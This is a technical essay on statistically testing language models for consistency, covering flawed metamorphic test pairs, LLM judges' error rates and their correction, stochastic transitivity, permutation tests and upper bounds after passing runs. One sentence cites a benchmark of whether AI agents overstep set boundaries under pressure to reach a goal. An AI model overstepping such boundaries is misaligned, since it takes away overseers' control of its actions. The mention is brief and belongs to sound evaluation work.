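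Rerunning failed tests does not filter out the false alarms caused by bad transformations. Cho and colleagues reran every failure nine more times. Of the false alarms that came from a faulty input, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the genuine faults. When a transformation changes an input's meaning, the two inputs should get different answers, so the pair will keep failing the test.

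Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, review 93 studies and conclude that valid relations are much harder to define for language models than for numerical software. Even the rule that paraphrases should get equivalent answers has exceptions, because small differences in wording or culture can justify different responses. A relation misses failures if it is too loose and raises false alarms if it is too strict. Their example of a sound relation is that "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should get the same label. This holds if the labels are positive, neutral and negative, but not if the model gives a score from 1 to 6.

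Testers increasingly ask language models to propose relations, which saves much of the work. Zheng and colleagues warn that a "validity bottleneck" may replace the old shortage of labour. In one early study that they review, ChatGPT proposed relations for nine systems, and many were vague, unjustified or wrong. A more recent one reports that reasoning models produced correct follow-up inputs over 99% of the time, but this was for data centres, autonomous vehicles and automata, whose inputs are more structured than prose. Errors also occur with program code, where many published transformations meant to preserve a program's behaviour turned out to change it.

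### Automated judges

The grant-scoring test compares two numbers, which needs no interpretation. If the model writes reviews in prose instead, testers need a way to decide whether the second review is less favourable than the first. They often use another language model for this, and a model or classifier used this way is called a judge.

A judge's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a real violation, and its *specificity* is the probability that it passes a case with no violation. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity misses one violation in ten and wrongly flags one clean case in a hundred.

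That sounds like a good judge. Suppose it examines 10,000 tests of a model that breaks the axiom in 0.1% of them:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No violation | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are true, and the flagged rate of 1.09% is eleven times the real violation rate. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula, which doctors use for screening tests. With violation rate r, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp,

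share of flags that are true = Se · r / (Se · r + (1 − Sp)(1 − r)).

When violations are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would give 10 true flags against 100 false ones, which is hardly better. Raising the specificity to 99.9% instead would leave 9 true flags against 10 false ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that false positives are also the main source of distortion in the measured rate when language models label rare breaches of a content policy.

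Real judges can be worse than the one in the example. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell similar from dissimilar items in 164 pairs taken from different peer reviews. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8% specificity). A judge with these rates would raise about 319 false alarms in the 10,000 tests.

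How much each error matters depends on what the test is for. In *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*, Lundberg and a co-author argue that a false alarm is worse than a miss. Tests are never exhaustive, so a miss only makes them slightly less complete, while false alarms make people stop trusting the test. This is right for someone looking for counterexamples to fix, but misses matter more to someone who wants to show that violations are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a system handling customers' transactions. If such a judge flags nothing, people can infer almost nothing about the true failure rate unless they have also checked some cases themselves.

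### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, one can work backwards from the flagged rate to the real one. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. The flagged rate q consists of the violations that the judge catches and the clean cases that it wrongly flags:

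q = Se · r + (1 − Sp)(1 − r).

Solving for r gives

r = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, q is 0.01089, so r = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models used as judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from human-labelled cases. In the paper's simulations, 95% confidence intervals computed from a judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time.

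The correction is undefined when Se + Sp = 1, because the denominator is zero. A judge with these values flags violations and clean cases equally often, so its flags carry no information. When the sum is close to 1, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

The formula can also estimate a negative violation rate, which is impossible. The example's judge produces 109 flags on average, but the number varies by chance. In about 18% of such runs it falls below 100, which makes the estimate negative.

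When violations are rare, the biggest difficulty is that the tester must know the specificity very precisely. If the flagged rate is 1.09% and the tester believes the specificity is 99.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate is 0.66%, more than six times too high. If the tester believes it is 98.9%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. Estimating a specificity near 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 clean cases checked by hand, nearly four times as many as the test contains. Edwards and colleagues show the effect in data from a study in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduces this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity was estimated from just 32 people without HIV.

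The judge's error rates on violations and on clean cases must also be the same in the labelled set and the test. Lee and colleagues make this assumption but allow the share of violations to differ, so a tester can fill the labelled set with violations that would rarely turn up at random. The assumption fails if the test contains harder cases, or if the judge is more accurate on one model's answers than on another's.

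*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a comparison between them less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did noticeably better with Qwen's. Fiedler advises anyone who reports a corrected rate to publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with their uncertainty, and to make weaker claims when sensitivity and specificity are poor.

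*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within set boundaries under pressure to reach a goal. Its judge flags too many violations, so its lower bound counts only violations that a program can verify. A second figure adds the judge's uncorrected flags, and the corrected rate is given only as a check on how much the judge's errors might matter.

### Remedies and their costs

Templates prevent many bad pairs. The tester writes a few sentence patterns, checks them once, and has a program fill in the blanks, as in "The team has completed a pilot study with [number] participants, which met all its targets". However, every application then sounds alike, and the result holds only for applications written this way. For paraphrases, *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) proposes an automatic filter. A classifier checks that the original implies the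 paraphrase and that the paraphrase implies the original, because checking only the first would let a paraphrase leave out important context. A second measure rejects unnatural wording. This filter cannot validate pairs in which one application has an added merit, because the longer application is supposed to contain information that the shorter one lacks.

A *null pair* is a pair of inputs that should get the same result. The simplest is the same text twice. One of Cho and colleagues' 36 relations makes no change to the input, and the models failed it 10% of the time, compared with 17% for paraphrases. More than half of the failures on paraphrases might therefore have occurred without any paraphrasing, although the two relations' inputs were not exactly the same. In the grant-scoring test, a null pair could also add a neutral sentence, such as "The applicants used the funder's online form",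 to test whether extra length alone lowers the score. Null pairs need no human labels, but adding one for every real pair doubles the number of calls to the model. They also can't detect cases where a particular merit implies something bad.

A second judge can remove many of the first one's false alarms with little extra work, because it only needs to look at the 109 flagged cases. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first judge's, about 8 true flags and 1 false one remain, and one more violation is missed. But judges often share their errors. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 50 would remain. Zheng and colleagues recommend using different families of models to write the tests, take them and judge them, since related models may have learned the same biases. Adding judges doesn't help if the pair itself is bad and they are asked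 only whether the second review is harsher, because they may all correctly say that it is.

So a person still has to read the flagged pairs and check the inputs as well as the outputs. At five minutes each, 109 pairs take about nine hours. A careful audit removes the false alarms, so the tester can estimate the violation rate without knowing the judge's specificity. Dividing 9 confirmed violations by a sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 10 violations in 10,000 pairs. The audit does not identify violations the judge missed, and reading passed pairs at random is a poor way to find them, since only about one in 9,900 is a violation. To measure sensitivity, a tester can plant violations by writing pairs of reviews in which the second is harsher, then count how many the judge catches. If the planted violations are easier to spot than natural ones, the measured sensitivity will be too high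 and the estimated violation rate too low.

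## What an axiom requires when answers vary

If a model's scores vary between runs, the rule S(F ∪ {m}) ≥ S(F) can mean several things. Let X be the score from one run on an application without the merit, and Y the score from a separate run on the same application with the merit.

### Four readings of "the score never falls"

The most literal reading applies the rule to every pair of runs:

P(Y ≥ X) = 1.

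This holds only if the lowest score the model can give with the merit is at least as high as the highest it can give without it. The model that gives a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.05, 0.7 and 0.25 breaks this rule even if the added sentence has no effect on its scores. Most language models can't satisfy it. Buchanan and Foster (2026) explain in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the standard formula for choosing the next token gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero, so there is always a small chance of a 6 without the merit and a 1 with it.

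The other readings compare the two distributions rather than single draws. They compare the means, the most frequent scores (the modes), or the chances of reaching or exceeding each possible score. The last reading, called *stochastic dominance*, requires that the merit never lower any of these chances.

Suppose the model just described gives the same application a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 once the merit is there. The readings then disagree:

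| Reading | Requirement | Without merit | With merit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of runs | P(Y ≥ X) = 1 | – | – | Broken: Y is lower in 17% of pairs |
| Average | E[Y] ≥ E[X] | 4.2 | 4.5 | Satisfied |
| Most frequent score | mode(Y) ≥ mode(X) | 4 | 5 | Satisfied |
| Stochastic dominance | P(Y ≥ s) ≥ P(X ≥ s) for every s | 95% reach 4 | 90% reach 4 | Broken |

A funder that rejects everything below 4 would reject this application twice as often because of its merit, although the average score went up.

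Stochastic dominance guarantees that the mean doesn't fall, but the mode still can. If the probabilities of a 3, 4 and 5 go from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4, no cut-off becomes harder to reach, yet the most frequent score drops from 5 to 4. The mode is therefore a poor choice unless the temperature is near zero, when nearly every run gives the most frequent answer. The mean suits a funder that averages many runs per application. For an applicant who is scored in a single run, dominance seems the best translation of the axiom. It is also closer to the literal rule than it looks, because if the runs with and without the merit are each sorted from lowest to highest and paired off, dominance means that no pair shows a drop, apart from sampling noise.

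These readings make testing harder in one respect. A drop from 4 to 3 in one pair of runs no longer shows that the model violates the axiom, because the drop is compatible with all three comparisons of distributions. The tester therefore has to estimate probabilities, unless the model's provider reveals them.

When a model chooses between two options without scoring them, an axiom is commonly read as requiring it to pick the better one more often than the worse one. Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, using pairs of investment portfolios in which one had both a higher expected return and lower risk. All twelve got a perfect score. The standard is lenient, though, since a model that picked the worse portfolio 49% of the time would also get a perfect score.

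### Two readings of transitivity

Write P(A, B) for the probability that the model chooses A over B when it must pick one. *Weak stochastic transitivity* treats the majority answer as the preference:

if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ ½, for all A, B and C.

This suits a model that has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. It holds exactly when some utility function gives A at least as high a number as B whenever the model chooses A at least half the time. The size of the majority doesn't matter, so 51% counts the same as 100%.

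The *mixture model of transitive preference* allows many rankings. For each answer, the model in effect draws a ranking at random and follows it:

P(A, B) = the sum of θ(T) over all rankings T that place A above B,

where θ(T) is the probability of drawing ranking T. The distribution θ can be anything, but it still restricts the choice probabilities. Any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B, since a ranking with A above B and B above C would have A above C. So the probability of choosing C over A can be at most the sum of the other two probabilities, P(B, A) + P(C, B). Rearranged, this is the *triangle inequality*:

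P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

With up to five options, choice probabilities fit the mixture model if and only if they satisfy this inequality for every ordered triple.

Neither condition implies the other:

| P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Left side of the triangle inequality | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | Satisfied | 1.25 | Broken |
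| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Broken | 1 | Satisfied |

Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time. Its majority answers give the ranking A, B, C. But it chooses C over A 45% of the time, which is too often if each answer comes from a ranking drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B, and the model gives each of those answers only 10% of the time, so at most 20% of the rankings can put C above A.

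Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 with a professor who meets a student three times a week. Given two places, she picks the one closer to the room where she has just taught. This ranks the places A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays, so she prefers A to B on two days out of three, B to C on two, and C to A on two. The student concludes that she is irrational, although each day's choices follow a transitive ranking by distance. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in majority voting in 1785, with three voters in place of three weekdays.

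This defence is only partly reassuring when the model advises a committee. A committee that asked each question many times and followed the majority answer would still end up with circular preferences, even if every answer came from a sensible ranking.

A tester also cannot check the mixture model by asking each question once and counting circles, because the professor's probabilities and fair coin flips both satisfy the model but produce circles at different rates. If the three answers are drawn independently with the professor's probabilities, they form a circle one third of the time, since (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. Three coin flips form a circle a quarter of the time.

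Coin flips also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so a model with no preferences can pass both tests. A stricter condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*, requires that when P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least ½, P(A, C) is at least as large as the larger of the two. It follows from the usual statistical models in which choices come from a single ranking plus noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether such noise could explain the violations in language models' choices and rejected that explanation in nearly all cases.

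*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a result that seems to be the opposite but is compatible with this one. A single ranking fitted to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, predicted other choices by the same models with 94.4% accuracy on average. A ranking can accurately predict which option a model usually chooses without accurately predicting how often the model chooses it. For example, if a model chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.55, the ranking A, B, C predicts every majority answer correctly, but strong stochastic transitivity fails because 0.55 is less than 0.9.

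### Testing ten Llama models with Bayes factors

When the number of answers is limited, the observed shares may break a condition by chance even though the true probabilities satisfy it. Song and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Weak stochastic transitivity only requires the choice probabilities to lie within a certain region, so the numerator is the probability of the observed answers averaged over that region. The denominator is the same average taken over all possible choice probabilities, transitive or not.

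The same Bayes factor is simpler to compute if all combinations of choice probabilities count as equally plausible beforehand. It is then the probability that a condition holds given the answers, divided by the share of possible combinations that satisfy the condition. With five options, that share is 12% for weak stochastic transitivity and 5% for the mixture model. If the answers leave hardly any doubt that the true probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, its Bayes factor is nearly 100% divided by 12%, or about 8. The maximum for the mixture model is about 20. If the answers all but rule a condition out, its Bayes factor is close to zero.

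Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles that psychologists had designed to tempt people into circular choices. In one set, the gambles run from a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning 4.00, so neighbouring gambles differ only slightly. Each pair appeared in both orders, with ten random seeds, and in six prompt formats that presented the chances and prizes differently. This produced 60,000 choices, or 20 answers per pair for each combination of model, gamble set and format. Testing two conditions on each of the 300 combinations gave 600 Bayes factors.

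They counted a Bayes factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence of a violation, one above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the condition, and anything in between as inconclusive. Only 11 of the 600 showed a violation, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and all came from versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions. Six of them were in the format with percentages and dollar signs, although the gambles were the same in every format.

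The mixture model had the highest Bayes factor in most cases, but this may not mean that the AI models drew on stable rankings. An AI model that always picked the gamble listed first would choose each gamble in exactly half of the 20 answers, because Song and colleagues pooled both orders. The Bayes factor for the mixture model would then be close to 20, because probabilities of one half lie well inside the region that the triangle inequalities allow. The Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be exactly 1, because any slight deviation from one half could create a circle.

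A follow-up on the same gambles found many more violations. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, read the choice probabilities directly from 20 models and so needed no Bayes factors. Averaged over all models, weak stochastic transitivity held in 78% of cases when the prompt gave chances as percentages and in 70% when it gave fractions. The two studies used partly different models, but they also applied different standards. With exact probabilities, a change from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to violate the condition, but 20 answers are too few to distinguish those values. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that with small samples, tests of weak stochastic transitivity are especially prone to false alarms when the probabilities are near one half.

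Some of the circles in the 2026 data don't look like chance errors between nearly equal gambles. Song and colleagues classified 6,000 triples of gambles and found 330 circles. In 222 of these, the model chose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance of winning when they were further apart, which is the mistake the sets were designed to provoke in people. In the other 108, it did the opposite.

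Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 increased the average number of sets satisfying the mixture model from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. This probably happened because a higher temperature pushes every choice probability towards one half, not because the models' preferences improved. Compliance with weak stochastic transitivity did not change systematically with temperature.

Putting a model's ten most recent choices into each prompt had a larger effect. Across twelve of the models, it reduced the average number of sets satisfying weak stochastic transitivity from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30. For the base version of Llama 2 13B, the number satisfying the mixture model ranged from 0 to 30 depending on the order of the questions. A result from isolated questions may therefore not hold for a model that compares many applications in one conversation.

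### Moral trade-offs and the order of the options

Gambles are artificial, and a model's choices between them matter to few people. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two acts is morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical well-being. One pair compared a boy setting traps to kill stray cats with the US ambassador joking in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

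Seven principles form 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues made six versions of these pairs, ranging from more to less severe acts, using acts that other psychologists had written and tested. They presented each pair in both orders to five models, which gives 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities. They tested every set against weak stochastic transitivity, the mixture model, and a strict condition under which the option placed higher in a single ranking must be chosen with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair. With seven options, the triangle inequalities are no longer enough to test the mixture model, so they used a program to search for weights on all 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

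| Model | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strict condition | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The other three models were Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. A single pass rate for "transitivity" would be misleading. DeepSeek's majority answers, for example, usually formed a ranking, but none of its sets had a clear winner in every pair.

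Reversing the order of the two acts should change nothing, but in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity it changed either the ranking of the principles or the triples that broke transitivity. This count includes small changes, since reversing a single close pair is enough to change a ranking of seven. Some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from the most serious violation to the second least serious. The verdict on weak stochastic transitivity changed in 8 of the 30 combinations.

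Wasson and colleagues argue that a model without a ranking can't be weighing one moral value against another, whatever reasons it gives. They don't claim the converse, since a model could rank the acts by something unrelated to morality. Their sets are also better evidence of how a model ranks particular acts than of how it ranks principles, because the acts within a version match only roughly in severity. In every version, human raters had judged the violation of physical care worse than the violation of loyalty. These differences in severity don't affect the transitivity tests, which check only whether a model has any ranking of the seven acts in a set.

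### How averaging creates transitivity

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies of models' moral views do. After averaging, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. They also largely agreed with one another, ranking violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad. But the averaged rankings matched none of the rankings in the individual sets, and Gemini's average satisfied the mixture model although none of its 12 sets did. Someone who saw only the averages would miss this and conclude that these models share a moral hierarchy resembling most people's.

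For example, suppose a model always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A when the options are listed in one order, and always makes the opposite choices when the order is reversed. Both sets of choices are cyclic. But averaged over the two orders, the model chooses each option in a pair half the time, and these probabilities satisfy both conditions.

Under the mixture model, averaging sets that pass always gives a set that passes. If two sets each come from a distribution over rankings, flipping a coin to decide which distribution to draw from gives their average, and this is again a distribution over rankings. The average may pass even when the original sets fail.

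When two sets of choice probabilities each satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, their average may satisfy or violate it. Wasson and colleagues give an example of a violation. In the first set, P(A, B) = 0.9, P(B, C) = 0.6 and P(A, C) = 0.9, which ranks the options A, B, C. In the second, the same probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which ranks them B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so A is favored over B, B over C, and C over A.

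Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to remove a preference for whichever option comes first. Both studies of gambles did this, as did Buchanan and Foster before testing transitivity, on which their twelve models scored between 0.857 and 1. The result then applies to the averaged answers. If a funder asks about each pair of applications in both orders and averages the answers, that average is the right thing to test. If the funder asks about each pair only once, a test on averages can pass a system that prefers application A to B, B to C, and C to A.

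### First tokens, repeated answers and reasoning

There are three ways to find a model's choice probabilities, and they don't measure the same thing.

Wasson and colleagues told the models to answer only "1" or "2", and read the probabilities of these two tokens before the model drew one. A single call therefore gives the exact probability of each answer. In the grant-scoring test, the tester could read the probabilities of all six scores the same way, and two calls per pair would then be enough to check stochastic dominance. Monotonicity would again be a 2-safety property, because the output would be a fixed set of probabilities rather than a random score.

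Some companies don't provide the access this method needs, so Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude. The method also ignores any probability on tokens other than the permitted answers. That probability averaged at most 1.6% for the models in the moral study, but it was about a quarter for Llama 3.1 70B in Buchanan and Foster's study.

A larger problem is that the first token may not match the answer the model would give if it could explain itself. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier findings that models give different answers when allowed to elaborate, and they had to switch off reasoning in every model they tested. Their study leaves open whether reasoning makes the choices more transitive.

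For a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of answer a to prompt x is

P(a | x) = the sum of P(r | x) · P(a | x, r) over all possible reasoning texts r.

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible reasoning texts. The token probabilities at the end of one reasoning text can't replace it, because they reflect only that text. Suppose the model's reasoning favours A half the time and B half the time, and its answer follows the reasoning 99% of the time. The token probabilities after one text would then put A at either 0.99 or 0.01, although its true probability is 0.5.

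The remaining option is to ask repeatedly and count the final answers. This works for any model and tests the answers users receive, but it requires many calls. With 20 answers per pair, the standard error of a probability near one half is 11 percentage points, and reducing it to 2.5 points takes 400 answers. Wasson and colleagues used 252 prompts per model, so this precision would require 100,800 calls per model.

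For a model that will score applications after reasoning about them, I would not rely on first-token results alone.

### Telling a real change from sampling noise

Two samples of a model's answers will differ somewhat by chance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test of whether a change to the prompt changed the distribution of outputs. The test works for free text as well as numbers.

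The tester draws k outputs from the original prompt and k from the changed one. An embedding model turns each output into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The tester computes how similar the original outputs are to one another and how similar they are to the outputs from the changed prompt. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much these two sets of similarities differ.

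To test whether this number is unusually large, the tester pools all 2k outputs, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of k, and recomputes the number for each split. If the change to the prompt had no effect, the true grouping is no different from a random one. The p-value is the share of groupings, counting the true one, that give a number at least as large as the true grouping's. The shuffling needs no further calls to the model.

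Rauba and colleagues put a healthcare question to nine models with and without an instruction to play a role. GPT-4's answers did not change significantly when it played a doctor or any of three other medical roles, but they did when it played a comedian or a reviewer for an AI conference. Gemma 2 9B's answers, however, changed significantly for three medical roles and for none of the four others.

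The verdicts depended on the choice of embedding model. With three alternatives to the default, all eight roles had a significant effect, including the doctor. Prompt length also mattered. At 800 and 900 tokens, no role had a detectable effect. Full grant proposals are usually longer than that, so the test may miss effects in them. A non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift in these similarities, and the two distributions may still differ.

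A second experiment asked for advice on heart disease and changed either details that should affect the advice, such as the patient's cholesterol, or details that should not, such as the name. The poster by Rauba and colleagues reports results for eight models. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected a significant change in the best model's advice in only 23% of the cases where the advice should have changed. We can't tell from this figure whether the model ignored the new details or the test missed its reaction to them.

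The test reacts to any change, including a higher score, so it needs one adjustment for monotonicity. If the scores are numerical, the tester can use the drop in the average score instead of embeddings. Suppose five runs without the merit give 5, 4, 5, 4 and 5, and five runs with it give 4, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The average falls from 4.6 to 3.8. There are 252 ways to split these ten scores into two groups of five, and 15 of them give a drop at least this large. The p-value is 6%, just above the customary 5% threshold. To test for violations of stochastic dominance, the tester can shuffle the scores in the same way, but measure the drop in the share of runs that reach each cut-off and use the largest.

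Small drops take many more runs to detect. If the scores vary as much as those of the model that gives a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.05, 0.7 and 0.25, detecting a drop of 0.1 in the average score four times out of five takes about 320 runs with the merit and 320 without it.

Testing many pairs further increases the number of runs needed. Among 100 pairs with no real change, about five will have p-values below the 5% threshold by chance. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 pairs, the threshold becomes 0.05%, and each pair needs about 890 runs with the merit and 890 without, or 178,000 calls in total. If the tester can read the probabilities of the six scores directly, 200 calls are enough for all 100 pairs.

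## What a run of passed tests shows

Suppose the tester has dealt with bad pairs and noisy answers. They read the probabilities of all six scores, check 3,000 randomly generated pairs of applications for stochastic dominance, and find no violation. This is evidence against a high violation rate, though it cannot show that the rate is zero. A short calculation gives the lowest rate it rules out.

### The bound after no violations

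Let r be the violation rate, the probability that a randomly drawn pair breaks the axiom. If the draws are independent, n tests all pass with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ.

For 3,000 tests, this is less than one in a trillion if r is 1%, about 5% if r is 0.1%, and 74% if r is 0.01%. By the usual convention, a tester rejects the hypothesis "the rate is at least p" if a clean run would then have a probability of at most 5%. The smallest p they can reject solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

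p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model passes all n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even complications.

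After 3,000 passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. After 100 passes, QuickCheck's default, it is 3%. After 5,000 passes, the number of tests Christakis and colleagues ran per property, it is 0.06%. Excluding a failure rate of one in a million takes 2,995,731 passes, or about 6 million calls to the model, since each pair needs two calls.

As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 95% confidence means that a system whose failure rate exceeds the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound. For 99% confidence, the tester replaces 0.05 with 0.01, and the bound becomes about 4.6/n. Statistics programs often report a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper limit is about 3.7/n, or 0.12% after 3,000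 passes. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that this interval gives 97.5% confidence. The true rate cannot be below zero, so only the upper limit can be wrong.

### When some tests fail

One violation refutes the axiom, but the tester may still want to know how common violations are. The standard answer is the Clopper-Pearson interval. If x of n tests fail, its limits solve

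P(x or fewer violations, if r is the upper limit) = 0.025,
P(x or more violations, if r is the lower limit) = 0.025.

With x = 0, the lower limit is zero.

| Violations in 3,000 tests | 95% interval for the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.0008% to 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10 | 0.16% to 0.61% |

After a single violation, the highest violation rate in the confidence interval is more than 200 times the lowest. To keep the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate at 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 tests with no violations, 4,740 with one, or 6,290 with two.

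### Use, oracle and model

These calculations assume that the generator draws cases as they occur in use, that the oracle is correct, that the model stays the same, that the cases are independent, and that the tester chose the number of cases in advance.

The rate r applies only to cases that the generator draws. If real applications contain combinations that it never draws, the bound does not cover them, and the model could break the axiom on every one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, where they note that one program can be far more reliable for some users than for others. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, therefore propose drawing test cases from inputs the model has received in operation.

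If the oracle misses some violations, the bound 3/n is too low. With an oracle of sensitivity Se, a clean run limits Se · r rather than r, so the bound becomes 3/(n · Se). If the oracle catches a fifth of violations, 3,000 passes give a bound of 0.5% instead of 0.1%. Medical reviewers have the same problem with drug trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

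The bound also applies only to the version of the model that the tester examined, with the same prompt and settings. A provider's update or a repair can make it worthless. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix may introduce a new fault, with no limit on the harm it can do. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. A tester who retrains a model after finding a violation therefore cannot count the passes from before the retraining.

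### Thirty variants of a hundred templates

Cases built from the same template are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 pairs come from 100 templates with 30 variants each. If the model passes one variant, it will probably pass the other 29, so those 29 add less evidence than 29 unrelated pairs would.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two variants of the same template. It is 0 if a violation in one makes a violation in the other no more likely, and 1 if all variants of a template pass or fail together. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for such clusters. With k templates of m variants, the effective number of tests is

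k · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 tests count as about 194. The bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

A simple model of failures gives the same figure. Suppose most templates are safe and a few flawed ones fail in half of their variants, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Thirty variants will almost certainly reveal a flawed template, so 100 clean templates show that at most about 3% of templates are flawed. Half of the cases from those templates would fail, or at most about 1.5% of all cases. Other failure patterns with the same correlation give smaller upper bounds, so the formula is close to the worst case for a given ρ. For example, if half of all violations came from templates that always fail and the other half were scattered singly, the bound would be only 0.2%.

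A run with no violations can't be used to estimate ρ, because the estimate depends on whether violations cluster in the same templates. The tester could use a value from an earlier test that did find violations, but this assumes that the new model fails in similar patterns. The cautious choice is to assume ρ = 1 and count each template once, which gives a bound of 3% for 100 templates.

Adding variants hardly helps, because at ρ = 0.5 a template never counts as more than two tests, however many variants it has. Using 3,000 templates once each would restore the bound of 0.1%.

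This matters only if the claim extends to templates the tester did not use. For a claim about these 100 templates alone, the original 0.1% still holds if the tester drew each template's variants independently. For a given average violation rate r, the chance of a clean run is then highest when every template has the same rate, when it equals (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰.

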